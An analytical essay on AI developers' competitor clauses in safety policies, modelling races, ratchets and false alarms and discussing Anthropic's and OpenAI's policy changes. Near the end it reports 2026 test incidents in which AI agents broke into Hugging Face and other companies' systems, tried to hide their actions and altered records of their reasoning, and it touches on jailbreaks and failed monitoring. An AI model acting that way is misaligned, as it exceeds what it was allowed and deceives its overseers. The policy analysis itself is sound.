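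If a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, the industry puts more into speed, and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic when it arrives. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects achieving AGI to leave it worse off. Dziuda explained, in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This resembles the marginal-risk argument in developers' policies, that a developer can go ahead because others have.

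Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on the number of competitors. When there are few, a firm may spend enough of the extra resources on safety to reduce the risk.

Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues find more reason for a firm to slow down first than the one-shot prisoner's dilemma suggests. According to UChicago Harris, if one firm can convincingly commit to moving cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. A downward clause, which lets a firm relax when rivals are careless, looks counterproductive because it weakens that commitment and gives rivals less reason to slow down. But each firm in the model decides only once, so the model cannot show whether punishing a rival later would work better.

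Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, come closest to modelling a clause. In their model, developers race over several rounds for a large prize. A developer that skips safety precautions works *s* times as fast but loses everything with a probability of up to *p*, depending on how often it skips them. Some developers always take precautions, some never do, and others take them in the first round and then copy the rival's previous move. Developers tend to imitate those that earn more, and the researchers calculate which behaviour becomes common.

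When the prize matters much more than the earnings along the way, safety is better for both developers if *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, because two unsafe developers share the prize *s* times as fast as two safe ones but risk losing it. An unsafe developer also wins the whole prize when it meets a safe one, so safe behaviour spreads only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). If skipping precautions makes development 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are about 33 and 78 percent. Between these thresholds, all developers would be better off if everyone were safe, but imitation leads them to be unsafe.

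The copying rule does not change either threshold. A copier follows a reckless rival only one round late, but in a race for a single prize that is enough to lose. In Han and colleagues' example of a short race, a safe developer needs 100 rounds to finish, so a lag of about 1 percent of the race defeats the rule. This suggests that matching clauses would deter very little if developers believed that the first to build a transformative system would win outright.

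Copying does better in long races, where the earnings from each round matter more than the final prize. In these races, both safe and copying developers can outperform unsafe ones. If outsiders rarely catch unsafe behaviour, copying works against unsafe rivals over a wider range of risks than constant safety does. If they catch it often, constant safety works better, presumably because copiers that turn unsafe also get caught.

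Han and colleagues also identify conditions in which risk-taking raises social welfare, but they measure welfare as the average gain of the developers in the race. If a catastrophe mostly harmed the public, counting that harm would leave fewer such conditions.

### From speed to safeguards

All these models are about speed. Fudenberg and Koh's firms choose only how fast to go, and in the other models firms trade safety for speed. None of them includes safeguards such as misuse filters, which a developer can weaken after an AI model is finished. Outsiders can test the filters on a released model, so they may detect carelessness there fairly quickly, but they cannot test how well a company protects its model weights or monitors its own staff's use of an unreleased system. A downward clause is therefore likely to deter visible carelessness better than hidden carelessness.

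Whether one developer's restraint encourages restraint in others also depends on how risk accumulates. In *Racing to Ruin*, only the most advanced technology creates risk, so a firm that stops first does not make the race safer for a rival that continues. Fudenberg and Koh conjecture that if firms close behind the leader also added risk, stopping would reduce the danger to those still racing and might encourage them to race for longer. Misuse safeguards could have this effect, because if one developer's strong filters lower the total risk of a catastrophe, a rival can drop its own with less fear of the consequences.

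None of the models contains a written clause. The firms respond to each other out of self-interest or by following a fixed rule, so a published promise would add nothing. Real developers are less sure of one another's intentions. Where racing and pacing are both equilibria, a published commitment could help rivals learn which one a developer intends to play. An upward clause with a clear trigger would do this better than a permission to relax.

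## How standards can fall to the least careful developer's

The racing models don't settle what happens when several developers each promise to be slightly more careful than the least careful one. A simple rule can illustrate this, though no developer follows it exactly.

### A rule with a target, a margin and a floor

Suppose a developer's safeguards have a level between 0 (none) and 10 (everything the danger calls for). Each developer has a target, which is the level it would choose if all its rivals were careful. It finds the lowest level among its rivals and adds its margin. If the result is below its target, it drops to that level, but it never goes below its floor. If *t* is the target, *m* the margin, *f* the floor and *r* the lowest rival's level, the developer's own level is

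max(*f*, min(*t*, *r* + *m*)).

This rule assumes that developers always relax their standards as much as they are allowed to. OpenAI's clause says only that it "could" relax, so OpenAI might relax less than the rule assumes.

Suppose that A and B both aim for 10, while C stays at 4 whatever the others do.

| Rule that A and B follow | Their level |
|---|---|
| No margin, no floor | 4 |
| Margin of 1, no floor | 5 |
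| Margin of 0 or 1, floor of 7 | 7 |

Without a floor, A's and B's standards depend almost entirely on C's. A margin of 1 puts them only one point above C, so if C dropped to 2, they would drop to 3. A floor of 7 holds however careless C becomes.

If A and B have no margin, they stay at 4 even after C leaves the market or raises its own safeguards to 10, because each sees the other at 4. They would also stay at 6 or 10 if they started there, since any common level persists. C's carelessness can therefore hold down the standard long after C has left or improved.

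Suppose A and B start from 5, each with a margin of 1. Each sees the other at 5 and moves to 6, and after five rounds both are back at 10. If only one of them has a margin, they still get back to 10, but it takes about twice as long because only that developer ever moves ahead. The margin restores the standard once C is gone, though it seems to matter little while C is around.

That recovery happens only if developers use the rule to raise their standards as well as lower them. OpenAI's clause has no rule for restoring a standard after relaxing it. If A and B used the rule only to lower their standards, they would remain at 5 after C had left, whatever their margin. The rule would then act as a ratchet, with one company's temporary lapse lowering the standard permanently.

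### When developers overrate their own safeguards

The rule also assumes that developers can compare their safeguards accurately. Suppose instead that there are only two developers, A and B, each with a margin of 1 point, and that each overrates its own safeguards by 2 points but judges the other's correctly. Each believes it is at 10 but is really at 8. A sees B at 8, concludes that 9 is enough to stay ahead, and relaxes to what it believes is 9 but is really 7. B does the same, and each then sees that its rival has dropped to 7.

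| Round | Level each believes it has | Level it really has |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 8 |
| 1 | 9 | 7 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 |

A and B keep lowering their standards until they reach their floor, or zero if they have none. Neither is careless or dishonest, and each can sincerely claim at every step to be more protective than the other. If C were still in the market at 4, A and B would end up below it.

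A floor stops standards from falling further, but a developer that overrates its safeguards will also misjudge when it has reached its floor. If A and B each have a floor of 7 and measure their own safeguards, they stop in round 3, when they believe they are at 7 but are really at 5. If the floor consisted of specific measures that an outsider could check, they would stop in the first round, at an actual 7.

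The outcome depends on whether the margins are larger than the errors. If both developers have a margin *m* and overrate themselves by *e*, their real levels change by *m* − *e* in each round. The levels rise if *m* is larger, stay the same if the two are equal, and fall to the floor if *e* is larger. Underrating the rival has the same effect as overrating oneself, so *e* should include both errors. If the developers differ, the comparison is between their combined margins and their combined errors, so one developer's generous margin can make up for the other's poor judgement.

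In a larger group in which everyone follows the rule, the two developers with the lowest values of *m* − *e* decide the outcome. If those two values add up to less than zero, the two developers pull each other down and everyone else follows. Adding another developer can therefore make a slide more likely but never less likely. A slide needs at least two developers that follow their rivals down. If B kept its safeguards at a true 8 regardless, A would relax once, to a true 7, and stop there. Of OpenAI and Anthropic, only OpenAI still has a downward clause, so the two could not slide this way through their clauses alone.

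Developers have overrated their own safeguards. OpenAI relied on sandboxes, sealed environments for training and testing models, until its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. It now says the incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone. Anthropic then found that its own models had breached real-world systems during tests, as Free Press Journal reported. Each company might have been just as wrong about its rivals, so these cases do not prove that developers overrate themselves by comparison. A company also learns about its own failures first, which could lead it to underrate its safeguards. But it knows about all its own measures and only some of its rivals', and it saves money if it concludes that it is ahead. I expect mistakes in this comparison to lead companies to relax their standards more often than not.

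OpenAI has promised to share information supporting its claim to be more protective than its rival, which is useful because outsiders could correct the comparison. It has also promised to confirm the rival's conduct rigorously, but it could still be wrong about its own.

### Has anyone used a downward clause?

OpenAI does not appear to have used its clause in the nineteen months after April 2025. It promised to acknowledge any adjustment publicly, so its silence is reasonably good evidence that it made none. That silence is weaker evidence about its Safety Advisory Group, which can take rivals' models into account without announcing it. Anthropic seems never to have used its footnote before deleting it in February 2026. Williams and Freund list triggering the footnote among the options Anthropic had at the time and did not choose.

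Much of the change in safety standards in 2026 was upward. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI concluded that the model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and required stronger safeguards. It later held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and began to train its frontier models without live internet access. The new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20 percent, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Measures like these are expensive, and a company looking for a reason to lower its standards to its rivals' level would be unlikely to have chosen them.

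In *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), OpenAI complains that it increasingly has to make important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. One example is its September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models, which it says did real harm to its competitive position. It now wants shared standards so that cautious developers are not at a disadvantage. As a first step, it published how its models have improved in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Those figures will help rivals compare capabilities, but they do not cover safeguards, and misjudging a rival's safeguards could start a decline in standards across developers.

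Anthropic also raised its standard when it delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei said that no specific incident prompted the decision and that the delay would be longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Anthropic's shares rose almost 16 percent that day. They had been trading for only eleven days and could have risen for other reasons, but investors evidently did not punish the delay severely.

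All this counts against the strongest version of the ratchet hypothesis, in which standards only fall. It is weaker evidence about downward clauses, because OpenAI tightened its safeguards after its own agents had attacked another company, and it would have been under pressure to do so whatever its rivals did. Nobody yet knows how it would respond if a rival benefited from a careless release.

### The dispute over Anthropic's rewrite

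The best evidence of competitors lowering a developer's standard is Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Anthropic had already been making its restrictions easier to loosen. Williams and Freund point out that the original 2023 policy allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only if AI would help in the defence. Under the second version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions if another developer was about to pass a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards. Since version 3.0, it has been able to do so even without a careless rival.

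Williams and Freund describe this as a change of baseline. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if others did not adopt similar ones. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and raises them if others adopt strong ones. Under the rule above, developers with positive margins who judged one another accurately would reach their targets from either starting point. But Anthropic promises only to match or exceed careful competitors, which amounts to a margin of zero, and developers with a margin of zero stay where they start. If every developer copied the new policy, they could all keep weaker safeguards while waiting for one another to adopt stronger ones.

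The obligations Anthropic gave up applied to more capable models. For example, protecting model weights against theft by states is now only a recommendation. Anthropic also dropped its commitment to make an affirmative case, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels.

Besides the collective action problem, Anthropic's announcement blamed the political climate, which had turned against regulation, and the difficulty of telling whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Slower studies gave ambiguous results, and by the time they finished, newer models had overtaken the ones studied. Anthropic therefore had little evidence to persuade other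 companies and governments to act. It also doubted that it could meet the highest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND considers its top level of security for model weights, meant to stop the most capable attackers, "currently not possible". Even a developer with no competitors would presumably have had to revise that part of the policy or stop development.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, defended it by arguing that a company should be wary of binding itself when it knows too little about the future to choose the right commitments. In his view, the old policy had worked where its goals were ambitious but achievable. For example, it pushed Anthropic to make its filters against chemical and biological misuse much harder to trick than they would otherwise have been. But he thought the requirements for the next level were out of reach, and that they created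 pressure to conclude that a model had not crossed the threshold, because crossing it would have meant a pause.

Karnofsky also denied that AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. He thought that some companies close behind the frontier would see a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity, not a warning. If those companies would rather race than have everyone hold back, no promise to match them can give them a reason for restraint, and mutual assurance fails. He also expected little from Anthropic's new upward clauses. He saw them as a signal of the company's intentions, with limited benefits and drawbacks, because Anthropic can rarely know how careful its competitors are.

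Some of the harshest critics agreed that Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, called it unworkable and said Anthropic should never have published it. He objects that people relied on it. He says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, as Ulysses had himself tied so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Anthropic gained goodwill from that impression, so in his view it should now face consequences for breaking a promise. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) includes Habryka's remarks and an older exchange in which Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, told a critic that the conditions for a pause were very clear. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy drew clear lines, not that the lines would never move.

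Mowshowitz preferred an open retreat to a quiet one, but he thought the new position was worse than the old footnote. The footnote at least applied only if a rival was careless, whereas Anthropic was now willing to cross a threshold first, even if doing so added a large risk. He expected Anthropic to use its rivals' behaviour as an excuse to go ahead almost regardless of the danger, and other developers to become less willing to make sacrifices for safety.

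Mowshowitz also criticised a statement by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, that the company would do as well as its competitors or better if all of them were transparently doing the right thing. He took this to mean that Anthropic would be only "as responsible as the least responsible major rival". That is too harsh a description of the policy, because Anthropic's own plan does not depend on its rivals. Mowshowitz himself expected the company to do much better than the least responsible of them. But he is right about the additional measures, because a single careless competitor releases Anthropic from the duty to match the rest.

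Chris Painter of METR warned that without the old thresholds, which could halt development at a particular moment, danger could build up gradually without ever setting off an alarm. The decline in the table is also gradual, since each step is small and looks justified by the one before.

Williams and Freund came to think that being honest is better than leaving in place a commitment the company would not follow. They still worried that other developers, many of which had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, would treat the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own. They also thought Anthropic could have promised more regardless of its competitors, such as a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals, or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability level. Such commitments would raise the minimum standard with relatively little burden on the company.

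Much of the disagreement is about whether the old promise affected what Anthropic did. If the company would never have paused, as Williams and Freund thought likely, then the rewrite mostly made the text match what Anthropic would have done anyway. Karnofsky's account suggests that the promise did have some effect, because a requirement that nobody fully enforced still led to better filters. He answers that such requirements work only when the goal is achievable. That is a plausible reason to stop requiring RAND's highest level of security, but a less obvious one for the level below, which Anthropic also moved to its recommendations. A company that had to keep trying might have got closer to that level than one that merely recommends it.

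By the end of November 2026, the rewrite had not led OpenAI to lower its standards. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and in August it announced tougher safeguards. Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost. Anthropic's six-week pause was probably shorter than he had in mind, but longer than he seems to have expected.

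### Amending the policy instead of invoking the clause

Anthropic could have kept its old policy and waited until it needed the footnote. Instead it rewrote the policy, which suggests that a clause allowing lower standards may matter less than the company's power to amend the whole document.

A clause that lets a developer lower its standards when a rival is careless is of little use to the leader, which has no careless rival at its own level to point to. Amending the policy requires no such trigger, so a company can do it in response to what it expects its rivals to do.

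Invoking a clause can also be more awkward than changing the policy, since Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall risk. Williams and Freund add that relying on the footnote would have tempted the company to argue that its added risk was small even when it was not. Karnofsky feared that using the footnote at the last moment would teach other developers that they can drop commitments once these become inconvenient, and he doubted that anyone would be alarmed enough to act. He preferred to explain a change of principle in advance.

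OpenAI's April 2025 revision illustrates the same point, although critics concentrated on the clause about competitors. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risks, responded that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said the company was signalling that none of its statements about safety were "carved in stone". *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes both and also reports that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. That goes further than the clause, which requires the rival to have been careless.

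OpenAI answered the charge of a race to the bottom with the conditions attached to its clause. But the condition that a relaxation must not meaningfully increase the overall risk would not necessarily prevent a gradual decline in standards. If OpenAI compared each relaxation with the situation just before it, every step could pass while the total increase in risk became large. To prevent this, OpenAI would have to measure each step against its original safeguards, which the framework does not require.

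The same revision made other changes outside the clause, so they had no such protections. OpenAI stopped assessing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people, and said it would handle that risk through its terms of service and by monitoring use. It also dropped its rule against releasing any model that presented more than a medium risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of quietly reducing its safety commitments because it no longer required safety tests for fine-tuned models, which are models adapted with additional training. He did not mention the clause in the comments Goldman and Kahn quote, and said he was happy overall to see the framework updated. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might give less priority to particular risks just as their models came closer to posing them.

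Some of these changes may have been sensible. One independent researcher told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion is difficult to test before release and that terms of service are a reasonable way to handle it. OpenAI also did not attribute the changes to competition, so they are not in themselves evidence of a ratchet. They do show that removing a requirement is much easier than relaxing it under the clause, because OpenAI did not have to confirm anything about its rivals or promise to stay ahead of them.

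Amending a policy can be slow and bring bad press. Karnofsky began pushing for Anthropic's rewrite about a year before it took effect, and newspapers widely reported the change as a retreat. A company that wanted to drop its safeguards within days of a rival's release could do so faster by invoking a competitor clause than by amending its policy. An amendment can also raise the standard, as OpenAI says its current rewrite will, although the company does not seem to have published the new text yet.

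No developer is known to have used such a clause so far, but at least one company has made a major amendment to its safety policy and justified it partly by what its competitors were doing. An amendment can lower both the target and the floor, whereas using a clause leaves both in place. A developer's promise to stay above a certain floor whatever its rivals do is therefore only as strong as the procedure for changing it.

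## False alarms and chains of retaliation

A developer that relaxes its safeguards because it believes a rival has been careless may be wrong about the rival. The rival then sees a real drop in safeguards and has a reason to respond, so a false alarm can spread. Game theorists have studied this problem mainly in repeated prisoner's dilemmas between the same two players.

### Copying a mistake

Suppose A and B both start with restraint and then copy what the other did in the previous round, a strategy game theorists call tit for tat. As before, each gets 3 if both show restraint and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. After round 2, A wrongly concludes that B has defected.

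| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Restraint | Restraint | Defects | Restraint | Defects | Restraint |
| **B** | Restraint | Restraint | Restraint | Defects | Restraint | Defects |

Only A's defection in round 3 results from a mistake. After that, each developer correctly copies the other's previous move, so they take turns defecting. Each alternately earns 5 and 0, an average of 2.5 instead of 3.

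Only another mistake can end the alternation. If the developer due to show restraint defects by mistake, both defect until the next mistake. If the developer due to defect shows restraint by mistake, both return to restraint. When mistakes in either direction are equally likely, the pair spends a quarter of its time in mutual restraint, a quarter in mutual defection and half in alternation, so each developer shows restraint only half the time. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, give the average payoff as the mean of the four possible payoffs, which is 2.25 here. Making mistakes rarer does not change this long-run average, because it delays recoveries as much as breakdowns.

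Mistakes about safeguards need not be balanced, however. Let *a* be the chance that a developer takes a rival's restraint for defection, and *b* the chance that it takes defection for restraint. In the long run, each developer then shows restraint for a share of the time equal to

*b* / (*a* + *b*).

Suppose two developers each strictly copy what they believe the other did last. If false alarms are three times as common as overlooked defections, each developer shows restraint a quarter of the time in the long run. If they never overlook a defection, restraint eventually disappears. The first false alarm makes them take turns defecting, the second leaves both defecting, and nothing brings them back. Getting better at spotting real defections without also reducing false alarms therefore leads to less restraint.

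OpenAI's promise to "rigorously confirm" a rival's carelessness pushes in the other direction, since it should make false alarms much rarer than overlooked defections.

People do not copy each other as mechanically as the strategies in a model do, but misunderstandings hurt them too. Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar found in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction* that random errors reduced cooperation when a person's partner strictly copied their moves. They studied generosity as a remedy.

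### Forgiving and making amends

Grim (1996), in *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma*, recounts Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund's 1992 finding that generous copying does better than strict copying in a population of strategies that make errors. A generous copier always answers restraint with restraint but lets some defections pass. Quarrels last a long time if it forgives too few defections, and rivals can exploit it if it forgives too many.

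The limit follows from two ways of taking advantage. A rival that defects once and then returns to restraint gains 2 in the first round, since it gets 5 instead of 3. In the next round it loses 3 if the generous copier responds, since it gets 0 instead of 3. If the copier forgives with probability *g*, the expected loss is 3(1 − *g*), which is at least 2 as long as *g* is no more than 1/3. A rival that defects all the time gets 5*g* + (1 − *g*) per round, which is no more than 3 as long as *g* is at most 1/2. The tighter limit decides, so a generous copier can forgive one defection in three. With *T* for the payoff from lone defection, *R* for mutual restraint, *P* for mutual defection and *S* for lone restraint, the general formula is

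*g* = min{1 − (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*), (*R* − *P*)/(*T* − *P*)}.

Among generous copiers, a defection leads to two retaliations on average before somebody forgives. If developers raise a false alarm in one round out of a hundred and never overlook a defection, generous copiers show restraint about 98 percent of the time, while strict copiers end up defecting permanently.

The share of defections a developer can forgive falls quickly as defection becomes more tempting. If the payoff for lone defection were 5.5 instead of 5, a developer could forgive only one defection in six, and if it were 6, none. Developers that think a careless release could win the whole market can forgive little. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that generosity works well against players that have not adapted to errors themselves.

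Under a rule called contrition, a player that has defected by mistake accepts the other's response without retaliating. A player loses its good standing by defecting without provocation and regains it by showing restraint. It keeps its good standing if it defects against a player in bad standing. A contrite player defects only when it is in good standing and the other is not. If A defects by accident, B defects in the next round while A shows restraint, and then both return to restraint. Robert Boyd's *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989) showed that a modified version of tit for tat can be stable when players make mistakes, in the sense that no other strategy can spread once everyone uses it. Constant defection is stable in the same sense.

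Contrition suits a developer that knows it has made a mistake, perhaps by releasing a model with a faulty filter. It could repair the filter, admit the fault, and not treat a rival's temporary relaxation of standards as a new provocation. Boerlijst and his colleagues ran 100 simulations that began with populations of constant defectors, and 79 ended with contrite copying or something close to it. But the players in those simulations made mistakes only in carrying out their own moves, not in observing other players' moves.

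Contrition fails when a player is mistaken about the other's conduct, as in a false alarm about a rival's safeguards. Suppose A wrongly believes that B has defected without cause, and defects in response. B knows it did nothing wrong, so it sees A's defection as unprovoked and retaliates. A takes this for a second offence, and the two alternate defections exactly as strict copiers would. Neither makes amends, because each believes it is in good standing.

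Another strategy, Pavlov, repairs such mistakes. A Pavlov player shows restraint if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects if they did not. After a misreading, both defect for one round and then return to restraint. But Pavlov deters defection poorly at these payoffs. A player who defects once against it gets 5 and then 1, the same total as two rounds of mutual restraint, so a player who values present payoffs even slightly more than future ones does better by defecting.

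### Price wars that nobody deserved

Pavlov players recover because they both punish for the same length of time. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, built a theory of cartels on the same idea. The firms in their model agree to limit output to keep the price high, but no firm can observe how much the others produce. They see only the market price, which drops when a firm overproduces but also when demand is weak. They therefore agree on a trigger price, and whenever the market price falls below it, all the firms compete normally for a fixed period and then limit output again.

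In equilibrium no firm cheats, and every firm can work this out. When the price falls below the trigger, they all know that weak demand is the cause, yet they start a price war anyway. If they ignored low prices because no one had cheated, each firm could overproduce without fearing a response, and the agreement would no longer hold. Once the others are competing, each firm also does best by competing.

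Green and Porter give the example of firms that receive price data once a week. If the price has a 2.5 percent chance of falling below the trigger each week and each price war lasts ten weeks, the firms cooperate for 40 weeks on average between wars. They have about one war a year and spend a fifth of their time fighting one. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for the cartel that American railways ran in the 1880s.

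A low trigger price causes fewer undeserved wars but also misses more cheating, so each war has to be longer to deter it. The earlier payoffs show how this works for two developers that value future rounds as much as present ones. Let *a* be the chance of a false alarm in each round of restraint, *c* the chance that the alarm follows a real defection, and *n* the number of rounds for which both then defect. A defector gains 2 at once and raises the chance of a war from *a* to *c*. Each war costs a developer 2*n* / (1 + *a n*) compared with its long-run average, which already includes the occasional false alarm. Defection therefore does not pay if

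*n* ≥ 1 / (*c* − 2*a*).

The table compares a strict trigger with a loose one, using made-up probabilities.

| | Strict trigger | Loose trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false alarm per round | 1% | 10% |
| Chance that a defection sets off the alarm | 20% | 60% |
| Shortest war that deters defection | 6 rounds | 3 rounds |
| Share of rounds in mutual defection | 6% | 23% |
| Average payoff | 2.89 | 2.54 |

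With the loose trigger, wars need to be only half as long, but they happen so much more often that the developers spend almost four times as much of their time defecting. If defection is less than twice as likely as restraint to set off the alarm, no war is long enough to deter anyone.

Several economists found that rare, severe punishment is generally best for the firms. Porter often found it optimal for the first price below the trigger to end cooperation permanently, according to a survey by David Pearce quoted in the blog post *The Green-Porter model and APS(1986)* (2010). Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986), in *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, allowed more flexible rules and showed that the firms still need only two levels of output and two ranges of prices. The firms either carry on as before or switch to the worst outcome they can credibly threaten. Milder responses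 to milder suspicions do worse because they have to apply in more cases, including many in which nobody did anything wrong.

The theory supports OpenAI's choice to require strong evidence before relaxing its safeguards, rather than relaxing them a little at every sign of trouble. The advice about severity does not carry over to AI developers, because the theory counts only the firms' profits, and a developer that dropped all its safeguards would endanger the public.

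A safety policy also can't openly adopt the logic of the price war, because OpenAI would then have to relax its safeguards from time to time when it was fairly sure that its rival had done nothing wrong, just to keep the threat credible. Its clause instead requires it to confirm a rival's lapse before relaxing them. That makes false alarms rarer and deterrence weaker, which seems the right choice when the punishment falls mostly on outsiders.

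Firms that cannot observe one another well may also do better with a less ambitious agreement. Porter (1981) showed in *Optimal Cartel Trigger Price Strategies* that the best agreement generally allows more output than full cooperation would, which leaves firms less to gain by cheating. Firms can restrain output less as their number grows and as demand fluctuates more, and with very many firms the agreement achieves nothing. For AI developers, this suggests that a moderate standard that rivals can easily check might last longer than a strict one they can barely observe.

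Finally, the firms in the model all see the same price, so they start and end price wars together. AI developers judge one another separately, using different information, so one may relax its standards without the other understanding why. A public announcement could partly replace the common price if it named the rival, set out the evidence and gave an end date. OpenAI's clause does not expressly require the company to publish the evidence of the rival's carelessness or to set an end date.

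### One false alarm under a downward clause

The rule with a target, a margin and a floor shows how far the effects of a single false alarm can spread when safeguards have many levels. Suppose A and B both have a target of 10, are both at that level, and take turns reviewing each other. A's first review wrongly places B at 6, and every later review is accurate. The table shows the level each developer chooses.

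| Review | No margin | Margin of 1, with a return rule | Margin of 1, no return rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misjudges B | A moves to 6 | A moves to 7 | A moves to 7 |
| B reviews A | B moves to 6 | B moves to 8 | B moves to 8 |
| A reviews B | A stays at 6 | A moves to 9 | A stays at 7 |
| B reviews A | B stays at 6 | B moves to 10 | B stays at 8 |
| A reviews B | A stays at 6 | A moves to 10 | A stays at 7 |

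With no margin, both developers remain at the level that A mistakenly reported. At its second review, A finds B at exactly 6, which seems to confirm its first judgement. An outside auditor who checked only the current safeguards would agree with A. Only a record of who relaxed first would reveal the mistake.

With a margin and a return rule, A and B are both back at 10 within five reviews. Without the return rule, the margin makes the fall smaller, but A and B remain at 7 and 8, and the next false alarm starts from there. If A then wrongly placed B at 5, A would move to 6 and B to 7. A series of rare, honest mistakes could therefore keep lowering both standards even if nobody was careless.

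A floor of 8 would limit the damage in all three cases, but without a return rule A would still remain there.

Prompt correction also helps. If A discovered its mistake and restored its safeguards before B's review, B would have nothing to respond to. A return rule that applied only when a rival improved would not cover this case, because B never improved. The rule would also have to require A to restore its safeguards when it found that its original evidence was wrong.

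Only OpenAI still has a downward clause, so if it misjudged Anthropic today, the relaxation would probably not spread to other developers. Having more rivals makes a false alarm more likely, because the rule follows the lowest apparent level among them. If the chance of misjudging any one rival is 5 percent a year and the mistakes are independent, a developer with five rivals has about a 23 percent chance of at least one false alarm each year.

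The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's upward clause for careful competitors. With five careful rivals, one false alarm would remove its duty to match the other four. Nobody would lower any safeguards, but the additional ones required by that duty would be lost.

### What could make a careful rival look careless

A developer that wanted to apply a clause today would have to rely largely on public evidence. Even fairly good evidence can mislead if carelessness is rare. Suppose that 5 of every 100 releases by rivals are careless, and that an alarming report follows 80 percent of the careless releases and 20 percent of the careful ones. Four reports would then be about careless releases and 19 about careful ones, so only about one report in six would be about a careless release. A second sign of the same strength would raise the chance that the rival was careless to 46 percent, and a third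 to 77 percent, but only if the signs were independent, which ten news stories about the same report would not be.

System cards, in which developers describe a new model's tests and safeguards, are the most detailed evidence of a rival's precautions. Their main weakness is that the rival writes them. A careful developer may leave out a filter or a monitoring method so that attackers can't learn how to avoid it, which makes its safeguards look weaker than they are. A careless developer may describe measures that work badly in practice. According to *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), Alan Chan, a research fellow at GovAI, told reporters that the evaluations companies publish before a release may not represent how they have used the model.

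Reports of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model past its safeguards, come from outsiders, so the rival can't edit them in its own favor. But one successful jailbreak reveals little about how hard it was to find, whether the answer would really have helped an attacker, or whether the company noticed and closed the account. The number of reports is also a poor measure of how careful a developer is. A popular model attracts more people who try to break it, and a company that pays for reports will receive more of them, so the more careful developer could easily have the longer list of known failures.

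Leaks can reveal what a company would rather hide, such as a skipped test or a dispute over a launch. But they usually show one document or one person's view, perhaps from before the company fixed the problem, and the leaker may have a grievance. A competitor would also find it hard to ask the rival for its side without revealing what had leaked to it.

The unauthorised actions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during tests in 2026 provide little evidence about the safeguards on the models that customers use, even though both companies admitted the incidents. According to Gioino, OpenAI had intentionally not enabled its safeguards during the test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models were running without the monitoring and filters of the public versions when they hacked three companies. A rival that concluded from these incidents that the companies' public filters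 were weak would have raised a false alarm.

A rival would be right, however, to draw conclusions about how the two companies contain and monitor their models internally. OpenAI's monitoring also failed to flag its agents' actions. But a developer could use a real failure in one area to justify relaxing an unrelated safeguard. OpenAI's rule that it may respond only in the same capability area only partly prevents this, because poor containment of a hacking model and weak filters against hackers both fall under cybersecurity.

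First accounts of an incident may also be wrong. Hugging Face disclosed the attack several days before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers, and until then an observer could have suspected any of several developers. Sam Manning, also of GovAI, said that the agents had tried to hide what they did and alter the records of their reasoning. Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review those records "super, super unreliable". If the company that ran the test needs weeks to establish what happened, a competitor is unlikely to do so sooner.

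Waiting for a full investigation would prevent some of these mistakes but add to the detection lag. Asking the rival directly is quicker, and an embedded evaluator could confirm the answer. Developers also need to avoid punishing honesty. OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their own failures, and a company that had never looked for such incidents would have had nothing to report. If rivals treated every disclosure as proof of carelessness, companies would have a reason to investigate and publish less, and later judgements about them would be based on worse evidence.

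## What counts as a rival's qualifying release

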